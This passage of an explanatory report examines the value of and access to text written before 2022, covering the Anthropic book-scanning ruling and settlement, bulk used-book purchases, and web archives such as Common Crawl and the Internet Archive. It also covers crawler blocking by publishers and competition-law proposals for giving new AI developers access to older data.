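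The authors also argued that letting companies train on books for free would destroy a new market in AI licenses. Anthropic replied that negotiating with so many owners would cost more than the licenses were worth. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that such a market could develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it. If other courts agree, a company that has bought a book in the United States will not need further permission to train on it.

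Alsup's ruling gives cautious companies a reason to destroy the books they copy, because he relied on the destruction of the originals. SmarterArticles argues that this rewards companies for destroying books, since a company that kept the paper would have two copies after paying for one. But keeping the paper may also be legal, because Alsup cited earlier cases in which courts had accepted copying that increased the number of copies.

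Willison took the decision as a precedent for buying and scanning used books but doubted that other courts would necessarily agree. The doubt is justified because a district court's ruling does not bind other judges, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors who sued had not shown that Meta's models would harm their sales, so authors with better evidence could win.

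### The $1.5 billion settlement

The rest of the case was about piracy. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. It covers 482,460 works, and claimants asked for payment on 440,490 of them. Fees and costs take about $122 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that this leaves $3,127 for each claimed work, which authors usually split equally with their publishers. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement and could receive about $21 million.

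Before the settlement, Alsup had ruled that training was legal, which left for trial the question of how Anthropic had acquired and kept the pirated copies. Associated Press (2026) nonetheless describes the payment as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude. *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (Authors Guild, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that none of its commercially released models was trained on either pirate collection.

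Anthropic also didn't buy any future rights. It must destroy the pirated files, and the authors gave up only claims over how it acquired and copied their works up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over later conduct or over Claude's output. A class member and two groups of lawyers have filed appeals, mostly about fees and who qualifies, which could delay payment.

### Who placed the bulk orders of 2026?

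In 2026 booksellers in several countries began receiving very large orders for unrelated, obscure books. The Irish Times' *A 'bananas' order for 5,000 obscure titles from a bookshop in Galway* (2026) reports the Galway order and others of €10,000 to €50,000 in Berlin. At Half Moon Books in New York's Hudson Valley, online orders rose from about three a day to dozens, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026). One New York bookseller said the orders had paid for two assistants and kept the shop in business (Edwards, *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores*, 2026).

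Booksellers suspected AI companies because the orders were huge, seemed random and were placed with little regard for price. They rarely knew who was buying, since online marketplaces hide the customer's name. According to TechSpot, an employee of the marketplace Alibris told sellers that "a couple of new bulk buyers" were behind the increase, but did not name them. Large resellers and recyclers also buy in bulk. Zoom Books, a Canadian company named in some reports, said its purchases were part of its normal recycling and trading business.

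#### ISBNdb

404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* (July 2026) reported that ISBNdb, which keeps a database of book titles and their identification numbers, was advertising a service to AI companies that would find them between 1,000 and one million printed books. Its website promoted books from before language models as "structurally guaranteed to be free of this contamination".

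ISBNdb gave a second reason to prefer books from before 2022. Some authors now hide characters in their text that people don't notice but that interfere with AI training. The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books* reports that ISBNdb presented older print as safe from such characters and promised never to reveal its clients' names.

On July 30, nine days after the first report, ISBNdb said it had removed the page and had "never purchased, scanned, or sold a book". According to 404 Media, ISBNdb described the page as "a test of market interest". The pitch is therefore evidence that a company thought the 2022 date would appeal to AI developers, but not that anyone paid for what it was offering.

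#### 2077AI

The second lead is an email from a group called 2077AI, which asked the Dutch antiquarian bookseller Pieter de Vries for quotes on 3,001 titles and the cost of shipping them to China. Sataua (2026) reports in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'* that most of the titles were published in 2020 and 2021 by academic publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley and Oxford University Press. Several other Dutch booksellers received the same request and also ignored it.

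The email did not mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer Sataua's questions. AI training is a plausible purpose, since 2077AI presents itself as a Singapore-based nonprofit that builds open datasets. The dates also suggest this, because these are nearly the newest books a buyer could choose while avoiding text written with ChatGPT. But a collector who already had older titles and wanted to fill a two-year gap would send the same list.

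#### Amazon

The strongest evidence about the anonymous orders concerns Amazon. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026) describes how a bookseller agreed to hide an Apple tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books, placed through the marketplace Biblio. The device traveled from California to Wisconsin, spent about two weeks in a distributor's warehouse, then went by road to an Amazon building in Las Vegas. That building contains a print-on-demand business and a separate operation called VGT3, where employees say they cut the bindings off books and scan them.

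*Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (Maiberg, 2026) includes a more detailed description of the site from an anonymous worker, who had seen library discards, boxes from London, and books in German and Russian. Many books were brand new, and whole pallets of Japanese books arrived, many of them still sealed. Staff scanned barcodes to remove duplicates before the books were cut.

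Amazon told Maiberg that it buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use". *Amazon Caught Destroying Rare Books to Feed AI* (Pereira, 2026) notes that Amazon has not confirmed that it trains AI on the scans. It is well established that one suspicious order ended at a building where Amazon scans and destroys books. AI training is the most likely purpose, but this is an inference, and one shipment is not enough to identify the buyers in Galway or Berlin.

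Bilanz's *Alte Bücher werden in kleine Stücke zerlegt und für KI-Training genutzt* (2026) reports that booksellers enjoy the extra income, but many fear that the last copies of old works will disappear this way. SmarterArticles found almost no verifiable evidence for stories about sole surviving 18th-century copies, and Anthropic denies that any of its programs acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books. Modern books are also easier to buy in bulk. Publishers began using standard identification numbers only around 1970, and a list like 2077AI's cannot include older editions that lack them.

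### Prices per million tokens

To compare these payments, the table below assumes a book of about 97,500 words, or roughly 130,000 tokens. The scanning cost assumes 300 pages at 10 cents each, the low end of the published prices that SmarterArticles gives. The last row is an illustration based on a writer who earns $30 an hour and finishes 500 words an hour.

| What the money pays for | Dollars per book | Dollars per million tokens |
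|---|---|---|
| Used copy | 10 | 77 |
| Used copy and scanning | 40 | 308 |
| Minimum damages for ordinary infringement | 750 | 5,800 |
| *Bartz* settlement | 3,000 | 23,000 |
| HarperCollins license for three years | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Newly commissioned writing | 5,850 | 45,000 |

The $40 estimate for a scanned book is consistent with what is known about Anthropic's spending. According to a *Washington Post* passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions*, Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, or between about $2 and $50 a book, depending on the exact figures.

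Licensing a book at HarperCollins's rate costs 125 times as much as buying and scanning a copy, although the text is the same. A trillion tokens is about 7.7 million books, which would cost around $300 million to buy and scan or $38 billion to license. The price difference makes it easy to understand why Anthropic bought used books instead of licensing them from publishers.

The settlement's $3,000 per work is damages, not a market price. Damages compensate owners and discourage others from copying illegally, so they don't depend on how useful a text is for training. The owner of a short children's book on the list gets the same amount as the owner of a 1,000-page history. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, but the parties agreed on $3,000 because both sides faced risks at trial.

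A company that buys a physical copy of a text owns that copy and may read it, cut it up or throw it away. If the copy is secondhand, the author receives nothing. A license gives the company permission to use the text, usually for a limited period, and often comes with clean digital files. It can also settle legal questions that buying a copy leaves open, such as whether a model may quote from the text.

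### How sellers and buyers arrive at a price

Since text costs almost nothing to copy, a publisher's costs put hardly any floor under the price. The publisher mainly needs to worry about losing other sales. For the buyer, the most a license is worth is roughly what it would cost to do without it:

highest price worth paying = copy + scanning + (q × damages) + extras

Here q is the chance of losing a lawsuit, and "extras" are benefits such as better files, new material or permission to display the text. Suppose buying and scanning a copy costs $40 and there are no extras. A buyer who expects to pay $3,000 in damages after losing would not buy a $5,000 license, because even a certain loss would cost less. If the expected damages after losing were $150,000, the license would be worthwhile once q exceeded about 3.3 percent.

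This calculation helps explain why a technology company might have paid $5,000 per book in November 2024, before any court had ruled on training a chatbot. Alsup's decision lowers q for purchased books, which should reduce what American companies will pay to license books they can buy secondhand. The settlement makes piracy more expensive but doesn't raise the price of a used copy, so it gives publishers less bargaining power than its size suggests.

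The ruling affects some kinds of text much less. An AI company cannot buy used copies of news that has not been published yet, or of a private archive that its owner never published. It may also want to train models in a country whose courts are less permissive. Sellers can charge more in all of these cases. For news, the demand for future articles probably affects the price more than the age of the archive does.

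Bargaining power also depends on size. Only a few AI companies can afford deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while thousands of publishers have books to offer. A single author has little bargaining power, because leaving one book out of the millions used for training would hardly change a model. A large publisher has more, because its whole catalog would be inconvenient to replace. HarperCollins's authors could refuse the deal but could not expect to negotiate a much better one alone.

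Secret contracts make prices even less consistent, because a publisher that doesn't know what its competitors received can't tell whether an offer is low. Marketplaces that hide the buyer create the same problem for booksellers, who might charge more if they knew the customer was Amazon. Used books have public list prices, though, and competition among sellers clearing old stock tends to keep those prices low.

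Ingram, the largest American book distributor, has warned publishers about AI buyers and offered them a way to opt out, according to The Next Web. Opting out can restrict bulk sales of new books through Ingram, but it doesn't control what happens to copies that readers and libraries already own.

### Does an earlier date raise the price?

There is little sign that AI companies pay more for text because it predates 2022. ISBNdb is the only seller in these reports that advertised the 2022 cutoff, and it says it sold nothing. The 2077AI list is the best hint that some buyers care about the date, but no completed purchase is publicly known. At the Amazon site, sealed new books went through the same process as old library stock, which suggests that whoever chose them did not require pre-2022 text.

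AI companies already wanted books before AI text was a problem. Anthropic downloaded its seven million pirated copies between early 2021 and July 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It valued them for their editing and style, which are still good reasons to buy books. Much of the text in books has also never been online, so a company that has already crawled the web gains new text from them whatever their date.

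A buyer might prefer a 2019 book to a 2025 one without paying extra, because competing dealers offer millions of used copies and a dealer who charged more for a pre-2022 date would lose the order to another. Low prices for old books therefore don't prove that buyers are indifferent to AI text. Measuring the value of the date would require comparing what one buyer offers for similar books from before and after 2022, with the same rights attached, and no such comparison is public.

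Old text is more likely to sell for a higher price if it has a single owner and no copies are for sale, as with a closed forum or a company's email archive. The owner could refuse to sell, and a buyer who needed the text could not buy it from a used-book dealer instead.

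## Who holds snapshots of the older web, and who may use them?

Anyone can download web snapshots going back to 2008 for free from the nonprofit Common Crawl. The Internet Archive has a larger collection that starts in 1996, but it offers old pages for reading and tries to prevent bulk copying. Since 2023, many websites have blocked crawlers from one or both organizations. The blocks prevent new captures but don't remove existing ones, so they barely reduce the supply of pre-2022 text. Publishers are now asking for existing captures to be deleted, which would reduce that supply.

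### The main collections

Common Crawl says its archive holds more than 10 petabytes of data. AWS, the Amazon cloud service that hosts the files, counts over 300 billion web pages, many of them repeat captures of the same address. The 41 snapshots from January 2022 to August 2026 contain two to three billion pages each, or roughly 80 to 120 billion in all. Well over half of the captures therefore probably predate 2022.

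Common Crawl also runs a separate news crawl, which began in August 2016. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) turned it into a searchable collection of 1.36 billion articles, or about 1.19 trillion tokens. The commercial news database Factiva has 1.12 billion articles from the same period. The Infini-News collection covers 117 months, 65 of them before 2022.

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine now has more than one trillion pages, according to EFF.

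Much less is known about private crawls. Google and Microsoft have crawled the web for their search engines for more than two decades, but a search engine mainly needs the current version of a page, and neither company publishes how many old versions it keeps. Most AI companies started crawling too late to capture the web of 2021 themselves. OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, and the Microsoft crawl behind MAI-Thinking-1 began in February 2024. Earlier models relied on the public files, and Common Crawl made up 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix, according to a lawsuit cited in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). AI companies therefore probably hold much the same old pages that anyone can download.

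| Collection | Text from before 2022 | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages since 2008, probably 180 billion captures or more | Anyone, in bulk |
| Internet Archive | Web pages since 1996, at least 468 billion captures | Anyone, page by page |
| National libraries | National websites, since 1996 in Sweden, 2005 in Denmark and 2013 in Britain | Mostly visitors to the library or approved researchers |
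| Wikipedia | Nearly every version of every article since 2001, except deleted articles | Anyone, in bulk |
| Software Heritage | Public source code and its history, more than 10 billion files by 2021 | Anyone for single projects, with conditions on large-scale use |
| GitHub's Arctic Code Vault | Active public code on GitHub as of February 2, 2020 | Nobody in ordinary circumstances |

Wikipedia is the easiest of these collections to date because its download files record the time of every edit. A researcher can use a file published this year to rebuild the encyclopedia as it stood on any day in 2021. The Arctic Code Vault, by contrast, is a backup against disaster and not a practical source of training data. GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, printed 21 terabytes of code on reels of film and stored the reels in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen.

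### How to get an old page

A researcher can look up a page from 2019 in Common Crawl by entering its address in the Common Crawl URL Index. The index lists each capture with its date, the file that contains it and its position in that file. The researcher can then download only that part of the file, often a few kilobytes.

Someone who wants millions of pages can download a whole snapshot or run a program on Amazon's cloud, where the data is stored. Each snapshot comes in three forms: the raw pages, a summary of their technical details, and the extracted text. The October 2026 snapshot is 371 tebibytes uncompressed, according to Common Crawl, so most people who only need words take the text version. Until March 2025 the crawler cut off any page after one mebibyte, so very long documents in all the older snapshots lack their endings.

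Visitors to the Wayback Machine enter a web address and pick a date from a calendar of captures. Programs can do this too, within limits. Its director, Mark Graham, writes in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the service is "built for human readers" and that staff use rate limits, filters and monitoring against abuse. The Internet Archive's terms allow use of its collections only for scholarship and research.

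Cost is part of the reason for this difference. Common Crawl publishes the same fixed files to everyone, and Amazon pays to store and deliver them. The Internet Archive looks up each page on its own servers, so a program that sends too many requests can slow the site for everyone. In May 2023, 64 machines on Amazon's cloud sent tens of thousands of requests per second for text from the Archive's public-domain books and took the site offline for about an hour.

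Common Crawl is better for building a large corpus, but it takes only a sample of most sites. The Wayback Machine is usually better for looking up the history of a single site.

Downloading a page doesn't give anyone rights to its text, which normally still belongs to whoever wrote or published it, and Common Crawl's terms of use cannot change that.

### More websites turn crawlers away

Site owners use a small public file called robots.txt to tell crawlers where they may go. To refuse Common Crawl's crawler, an owner adds the lines "User-agent: CCBot", which names the crawler, and "Disallow: /", which covers the whole site. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies showing that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed such rules.

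The best-known study of these files is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data. The researchers took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each of three public training sets built from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). This gave them 3,950 different domains, to which they added 10,000 random ones. They used the Wayback Machine to read each domain's robots.txt month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

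The study counted a token as restricted if its domain fully blocked at least one crawler run by any of five AI developers, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. In one year, the restricted share of text from the largest domains rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. In the complete datasets, it rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. News sites led the change, and by April 2024 nearly 45 percent of the tokens from large news domains were restricted.

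Most of the blocks targeted OpenAI, whose crawlers were no longer allowed to visit domains supplying 25.9 percent of the tokens from C4's largest sources. The share was 13.3 percent for Common Crawl and 3.2 percent for the Internet Archive. Longpre and colleagues measured how much of the text a crawler that obeys site owners' rules could no longer collect again. The text itself is still in C4, which comes entirely from an April 2019 crawl and is not changed by rules written in 2024.

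In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites and found that 9.5 percent fully blocked Common Crawl and 10.6 percent blocked GPTBot. More popular sites were stricter, and a quarter of the top thousand blocked GPTBot. These are percentages of sites, not tokens, so we can't tell from them whether the 2024 trend continued.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also checked addresses in FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from FineWeb. More than 20 percent of its tokens that Common Crawl gathered before 2024 came from domains that now bar Common Crawl's crawler from those pages. Anyone may still download the old copies, but a developer who crawled the web today and obeyed robots.txt could not collect those tokens.

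More reputable news sites are more likely to block AI crawlers. Among outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check considers highly factual, 55.4 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7 percent of those it rates low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and reports a similar, growing gap. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that just under 60 percent of the 500 largest news sites block AI crawlers, compared with less than 10 percent of top retailers.

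Older snapshots contain more mainstream journalism, an advantage unrelated to AI-written text. Highly factual outlets supplied 0.46 percent of the tokens in FineWeb's first 2020 release but 0.26 percent in 2025. In Common Crawl's news archive, monthly articles peaked at 18.1 million in November 2022 and then fell, which Lazzaroni and colleagues tentatively attribute to websites blocking crawlers. The loss doesn't seem to extend to educational writing, since the share of FineWeb that passes the educational filter rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterward.

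### The Internet Archive gets caught up in it

AI companies that cannot crawl a site directly could copy its pages from an archive instead. In August 2025, Reddit restricted the Wayback Machine to Reddit's home page because, it said, AI companies had been scraping its posts from the archive. Fortune (2026) groups the newspapers' blocks with Reddit's.

In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab found that 241 news sites blocked at least one crawler linked to the Internet Archive. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that the count had reached 382 by May, including 342 local sites. The rise is partly due to a wider search, because the reporters had added sites by hand and three more crawler names. Some of the blocks may also have no effect, since the Archive says it does not use one of the listed crawlers. *The New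 York Times* went beyond robots.txt and blocked the Archive's crawler by technical means.

Publishers have a commercial reason to restrict the Internet Archive's access to their sites, because an AI company has less need to license a publisher's archive if it can copy the same articles elsewhere for free. MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard* reports that *The Times* told Nieman Lab the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to the newspaper's articles. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* quotes Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at *The Guardian*, calling the Archive's API "an obvious place" for AI companies to plug in their machines and the Wayback Machine "less risky".

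The publishers' concerns have some foundation, given Reddit's account and the flood of requests in 2023, though Graham calls them "understandable, but unfounded". But no news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine, and a company that wanted articles in bulk would find Common Crawl far more convenient.

The people who lose access include local journalists and historians. Deck and Tameez quote B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news left and depends on archived stories from closed papers. An outside archive also preserves the original version of an article if the newspaper later changes it. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* predicts that historians studying 2025 will find content farms and conspiracy sites in the archive but not *The Times* or *The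 Guardian*. In The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, Michael Nelson, a computer scientist who studies web archives, calls the archives collateral damage.

The blocks make little difference to text from before 2022, because the Archive has already saved most of the old articles it was going to save. They protect future articles, which are a large part of what publishers sell in AI licenses, but they also keep those articles out of the historical record. Letting the Archive save new stories on condition that it keeps them closed for some years would serve publishers and the historical record better than a complete block, though publishers would have to trust the Archive to do so.

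### Deleting what the archives already hold

A publisher that wants old copies removed has to ask the archive. *The New York Times* sent Common Crawl such a request in July 2023. The archive then contained at least 16 million records from Times websites, according to the paper's lawsuit against OpenAI, as cited by PPC Land. In November 2023 a Times spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied.

Two years later, the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that many Times articles were still there. According to Mashable, Reisner found no sign that Common Crawl had fulfilled any of the publishers' requests or had modified its archives since 2016. One organization had received emails saying the removal was 50 percent, then 70 percent, then 80 percent complete.

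Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* and denied lying to publishers. Skrenta explained that the archive uses WARC files, a standard format among web archivists, and cannot edit them after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, Common Crawl leaves the disputed addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. Skrenta added that "no captures" in the index was never meant to prove that a page was gone.

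This explanation is only partly convincing. The format allows Common Crawl to write a new file without the disputed pages and withdraw the old one. Doing this across 10 petabytes would be slow, and researchers who had cited the original file could no longer repeat their studies exactly. These are good reasons to avoid deletion, but they don't make it impossible, and a publisher who was told "80 percent complete" was entitled to expect that the pages were being removed.

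Hiding pages in the index also affects the wrong people. It keeps an article from a historian who looks it up, but not from an AI developer who processes whole files without using the index.

In June 2026, Tobitt reported, the trade body Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a legal demand to stop collecting its members' articles and remove those already in the datasets. The trade body's lawyers objected to the whole system of opt-out requests, arguing that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". One entry in Common Crawl's public registry of opt-outs covers more than 900 news websites. Danielle Coffey, head of another trade group, the News/Media Alliance, told MediaPost that Common Crawl fails to remove content it has already taken.

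If the publishers win, the main public copy of much pre-2022 news will disappear. Copies in C4, RefinedWeb and other derived datasets will remain until their hosts remove them too, and copies on AI companies' own disks will remain until a court orders them deleted. University researchers and new companies would therefore lose more than the companies that downloaded the archive years ago, even though the publishers' complaint is mainly about the large AI developers.

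### Could the copies be lost?

*The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (Yorulmazlar, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible by October 2023. At a constant rate, that is about 4.7 percent a year, so roughly a fifth of the pages online at the end of 2021 would have disappeared by now. Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl, so Common Crawl had captured the missing pages before they disappeared. Pages that no crawler visited may be disappearing faster, but nobody can count them.

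Saving a site takes little equipment. Yorulmazlar wrote a program that submitted the web pages of a school in Tehran to the Wayback Machine, and ran it about 580 times in three months on a free service from GitHub. The program still had to be monitored, because GitHub switches off scheduled programs after 60 days without activity in a project. Yorulmazlar noticed 12 days after this happened.

Large archives face bigger legal risks. Four book publishers sued the Internet Archive in 2020 for lending scanned books, and an appeals court ruled against the Archive in September 2024. Record companies also sued over its digitized 78-rpm records, seeking hundreds of millions of dollars, and settled in 2025. A judgment large enough to bankrupt the Archive would also have put the web pages in its Wayback Machine at risk, although neither case concerned them.

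In October 2024 attackers stole the details of 31 million Internet Archive accounts and took the site offline for days. A ransomware attack on the British Library a year earlier cut off access to the UK's web archive for far longer. Neither attack is known to have destroyed saved pages.

Common Crawl is vulnerable because it depends on few supporters. One family foundation paid for nearly everything for over 15 years, and Amazon hosts the data for free. OpenAI and Anthropic have donated, but Skrenta says their donations are a small fraction of the budget and give them no influence over what the archive collects or removes. At $30 a terabyte, the disks for one full copy would cost about $340,000, before staff, power and spares. A university or national library could afford that, and the copy would protect the archive if Amazon stopped hosting it for free.

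### Collections that need nobody's permission

Published datasets disappear too. Books3, one of the pirated collections that Anthropic downloaded, went offline after a copyright complaint. So did MATH, a widely used set of test problems, as Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) recount in *Common Corpus*. Researchers who had built on these datasets could no longer repeat or check their work. Several groups have responded by assembling text that is out of copyright or licensed for any use.

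Langlais and colleagues built Common Corpus, the largest of these collections. It combines government documents, scientific papers, code, openly licensed web pages and old books and newspapers, including about two million books from the Internet Archive. Common Pile is a similar collection in English only. In 2025, Harvard's library released Institutional Books, a collection of 983,004 of its volumes that Google had scanned.

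| Collection | Tokens | Languages | Age of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | 9 with at least 10 billion tokens each | About 44% from books and periodicals whose copyright has expired, the rest up to 2024 |
| Common Pile | 1 trillion | English | Mostly recent |
| Institutional Books | 242 billion | More than 250 | All from printed books, mostly of the 19th and early 20th centuries |

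Common Corpus records the year of each document, so users can set any cutoff. It also adds text that most developers don't have. When Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, fewer than 2 percent of pages overlapped. Two small models they trained on it performed about as well as others of their size, but that is weak evidence that two trillion tokens would be enough for a large model, and Qwen3 was trained on 18 times as many.

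Scanning software misreads worn type in the old books, so Langlais and colleagues had to build tools to correct the errors. The language is also dated, because copyright in the United States has expired only on books published before 1931. That leaves a gap of some 90 years before chatbots arrived. Court rulings, patents, research papers and Wikipedia fill part of that gap, but they are all formal writing. Very little of what ordinary people wrote to each other online in 2005 or 2019 is free of copyright, so researchers who want that writing still have to use the web snapshots.

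## Should the law give newcomers access to older data?

There is a good case for laws that protect the surviving copies of pre-2022 text, but so far only a weak one for forcing companies to share their private collections. Newcomers can already download a lot of old web text, and developers can train strong models on recent text. The data that only established companies have is mostly private writing such as email, which privacy law makes very hard to share.

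### The argument for a right of access

Burden and colleagues, a group of AI researchers and legal scholars, argue for giving newcomers access to older data in a post that condenses their paper, *Legal Aspects of Access to Human-Generated Data*. A company that starts today can raise money for chips, electricity and engineers, but it can't crawl the web as it was in 2021. Companies that saved text at the time may refuse to sell or share it. Their chatbots also add AI-written text to the web, so the text a newcomer can collect gets worse as these products become more popular.

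Established companies also get more human feedback. After pretraining, developers improve a model by having people rate its answers. Most raters are paid workers, but a company with millions of users can also ask those users to click thumbs up or down. A newcomer has few users, and with so few ratings it struggles to build a product that would attract more users.

The companies that pollute the web are only partly the same as those that hold old text, but the argument treats them as one group. OpenAI's chatbot has probably produced more text than any other, but OpenAI announced its crawler only in 2023 and never ran an email service. Google and Microsoft have run both search engines and email for decades, so a duty to share would be a far greater burden on them than on OpenAI.

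### What existing law can do

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Regulators could use it if a forum licensed its archive to one AI company and promised to refuse all others. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) warns that a single contract can keep decades of news reporting from competitors, and that volume discounts or early access can have a similar effect without an exclusivity clause. But Article 101 doesn't apply to a company that decides on its own not to share its data.

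Merger law has a similar gap. When a large company buys a smaller one, a competition authority can block the deal or make the buyer open its datasets to rivals. It can't use this power on data that a company gathered without a merger.

A refusal to share falls under Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. According to Burden and colleagues, a claimant has to show three things:

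- the holder is dominant in the relevant market
- it abuses that position by keeping others from the data
- it has no justification for refusing

They consider these conditions very hard to meet. The holder can cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy, and the parties may argue over evidence for years.

EU courts have usually also asked whether the claimant could manage without what it wants. In the *Bronner* case of 1998, the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper group could keep a smaller rival out of its home-delivery network if the rival had other ways to deliver papers. In a February 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the court relaxed this requirement for platforms that a company builds for outsiders to use. An email archive is not such a platform, so an AI company would probably still have to show that it had no substitute for the old text.

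If a newcomer won a claim for access, the court would still have to decide how to provide it. It could order the holder to hand over a copy, open an interface to the data, or allow federated learning, in which the newcomer's model trains on the data without the data leaving the holder. The court would usually have to set a payment too.

Section 20(1a) of Germany's competition act, added in 2021, can help a company get access to another company's data that it depends on, even when the holder isn't dominant. The provision had not yet proved effective when Burden and colleagues wrote. They suspect that start-ups in need of venture capital don't want to base their business on a long lawsuit against a technology giant.

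They had more hope for American courts, which were then considering whether to break up some of the giants. Two federal judges have since found that Google illegally maintained monopolies but declined to break it up (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). The judge in the search case did order Google to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed and, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, asked for a hearing as early as December 9.

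The EU's AI Act instead tries to make future text easier to sort. Article 50 requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect, with an exception for tools that only help with standard editing. A crawler could then skip marked pages. But this doesn't help identify the unmarked AI text already online, and a mark stored in a file's metadata is lost when someone pastes the words into a new page. Marking would also help established companies as much as newcomers. Burden and colleagues call it a step in the right direction, but note that the act's rules on data quality apply to AI developers and not to the companies that supply the data.

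### Google's search data as a test case

The existing law closest to their proposal is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on seven very large platform companies without anyone having to prove an abuse first. Article 6(11) requires Google to give competing search engines anonymized data about what people search for and click on.

Google began offering a dataset in March 2024. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* states that Google's method removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries and that the dataset had no meaningful uptake.

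On July 16, 2026, the Commission issued binding instructions under which chatbots that search the web now qualify for Google's data, along with ordinary search engines. Recipients will pay Google's costs of preparing and delivering the data, plus a reasonable return on the capital this requires. An independent auditor must approve each recipient before it gets any data and check it every year afterwards. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, objects that nobody outside Google audits the cost and filtering figures that Google reports, according to *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026).

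These rules settle many of the practical questions that Burden and colleagues raised about who gets data, in what form and at what price. A small start-up would not qualify, because an applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and two years of service there, or more than €50 million in investment if the company is less than two years old.

The decision does not help AI developers who want old text. Recipients get a feed of recent searches, which they may not use to train general-purpose AI models. Sharing starts in January 2027, nearly three years after Google first had to comply.

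The EU looks unlikely to extend the Digital Markets Act soon, although Burden and colleagues thought amending it would be fairly easy. In April, the European Commission concluded in its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) that the act "does not need to be revised". Many people who responded to this first official review wanted the act to cover AI and cloud computing, as Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*.

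### A trustee and a royalty fund

Because existing law falls short, Burden and colleagues propose that a trusted body, perhaps an international organization, store whatever pre-2022 data still exists and add newer text that it can verify. They think even text from 2024 might be clean enough. Companies with large uncontaminated datasets would have to give access to anyone who could show a need for it. Developers would pay into a global fund each time they trained on the data, and the fee could depend on how important that training was to a commercial product. Noncommercial research might be free. The fund would cover the trusted body's costs and pay the main contributors.

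One model for this is the licensing of standard-essential patents. Every 5G phone must use certain patented inventions because the technical standard requires them. Patent owners who help write such a standard generally promise to license their inventions to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Another model is the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, under which a company that develops a drug from a foreign plant may have to get permission from the plant's country of origin and share the benefits with it. A separate treaty on crop seeds is closer to the proposal because it has standard terms and a common fund.

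Neither the patent system nor the Nagoya Protocol fits old text well. Patent owners accept limits on their prices because they want their inventions included in a technical standard, while a company that stored its customers' email made no such agreement. A developer can also train a model without almost any particular web page, whereas a phone maker can't avoid using an essential patent. The Nagoya Protocol relies on governments to represent the source of a plant, but web text comes from hundreds of millions of people.

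Paying everyone who wrote the data would be difficult. Suppose developers paid $1 billion for access to 27 trillion tokens, roughly the pre-2022 part of the public collection RedPajama-V2. That is $37 per million tokens. The author of a typical book would receive about $5, and someone who had written 10,000 words on forums would receive 50 cents. Finding them would cost more than the payments, so the money would do more good if it went to archives and writers' organizations.

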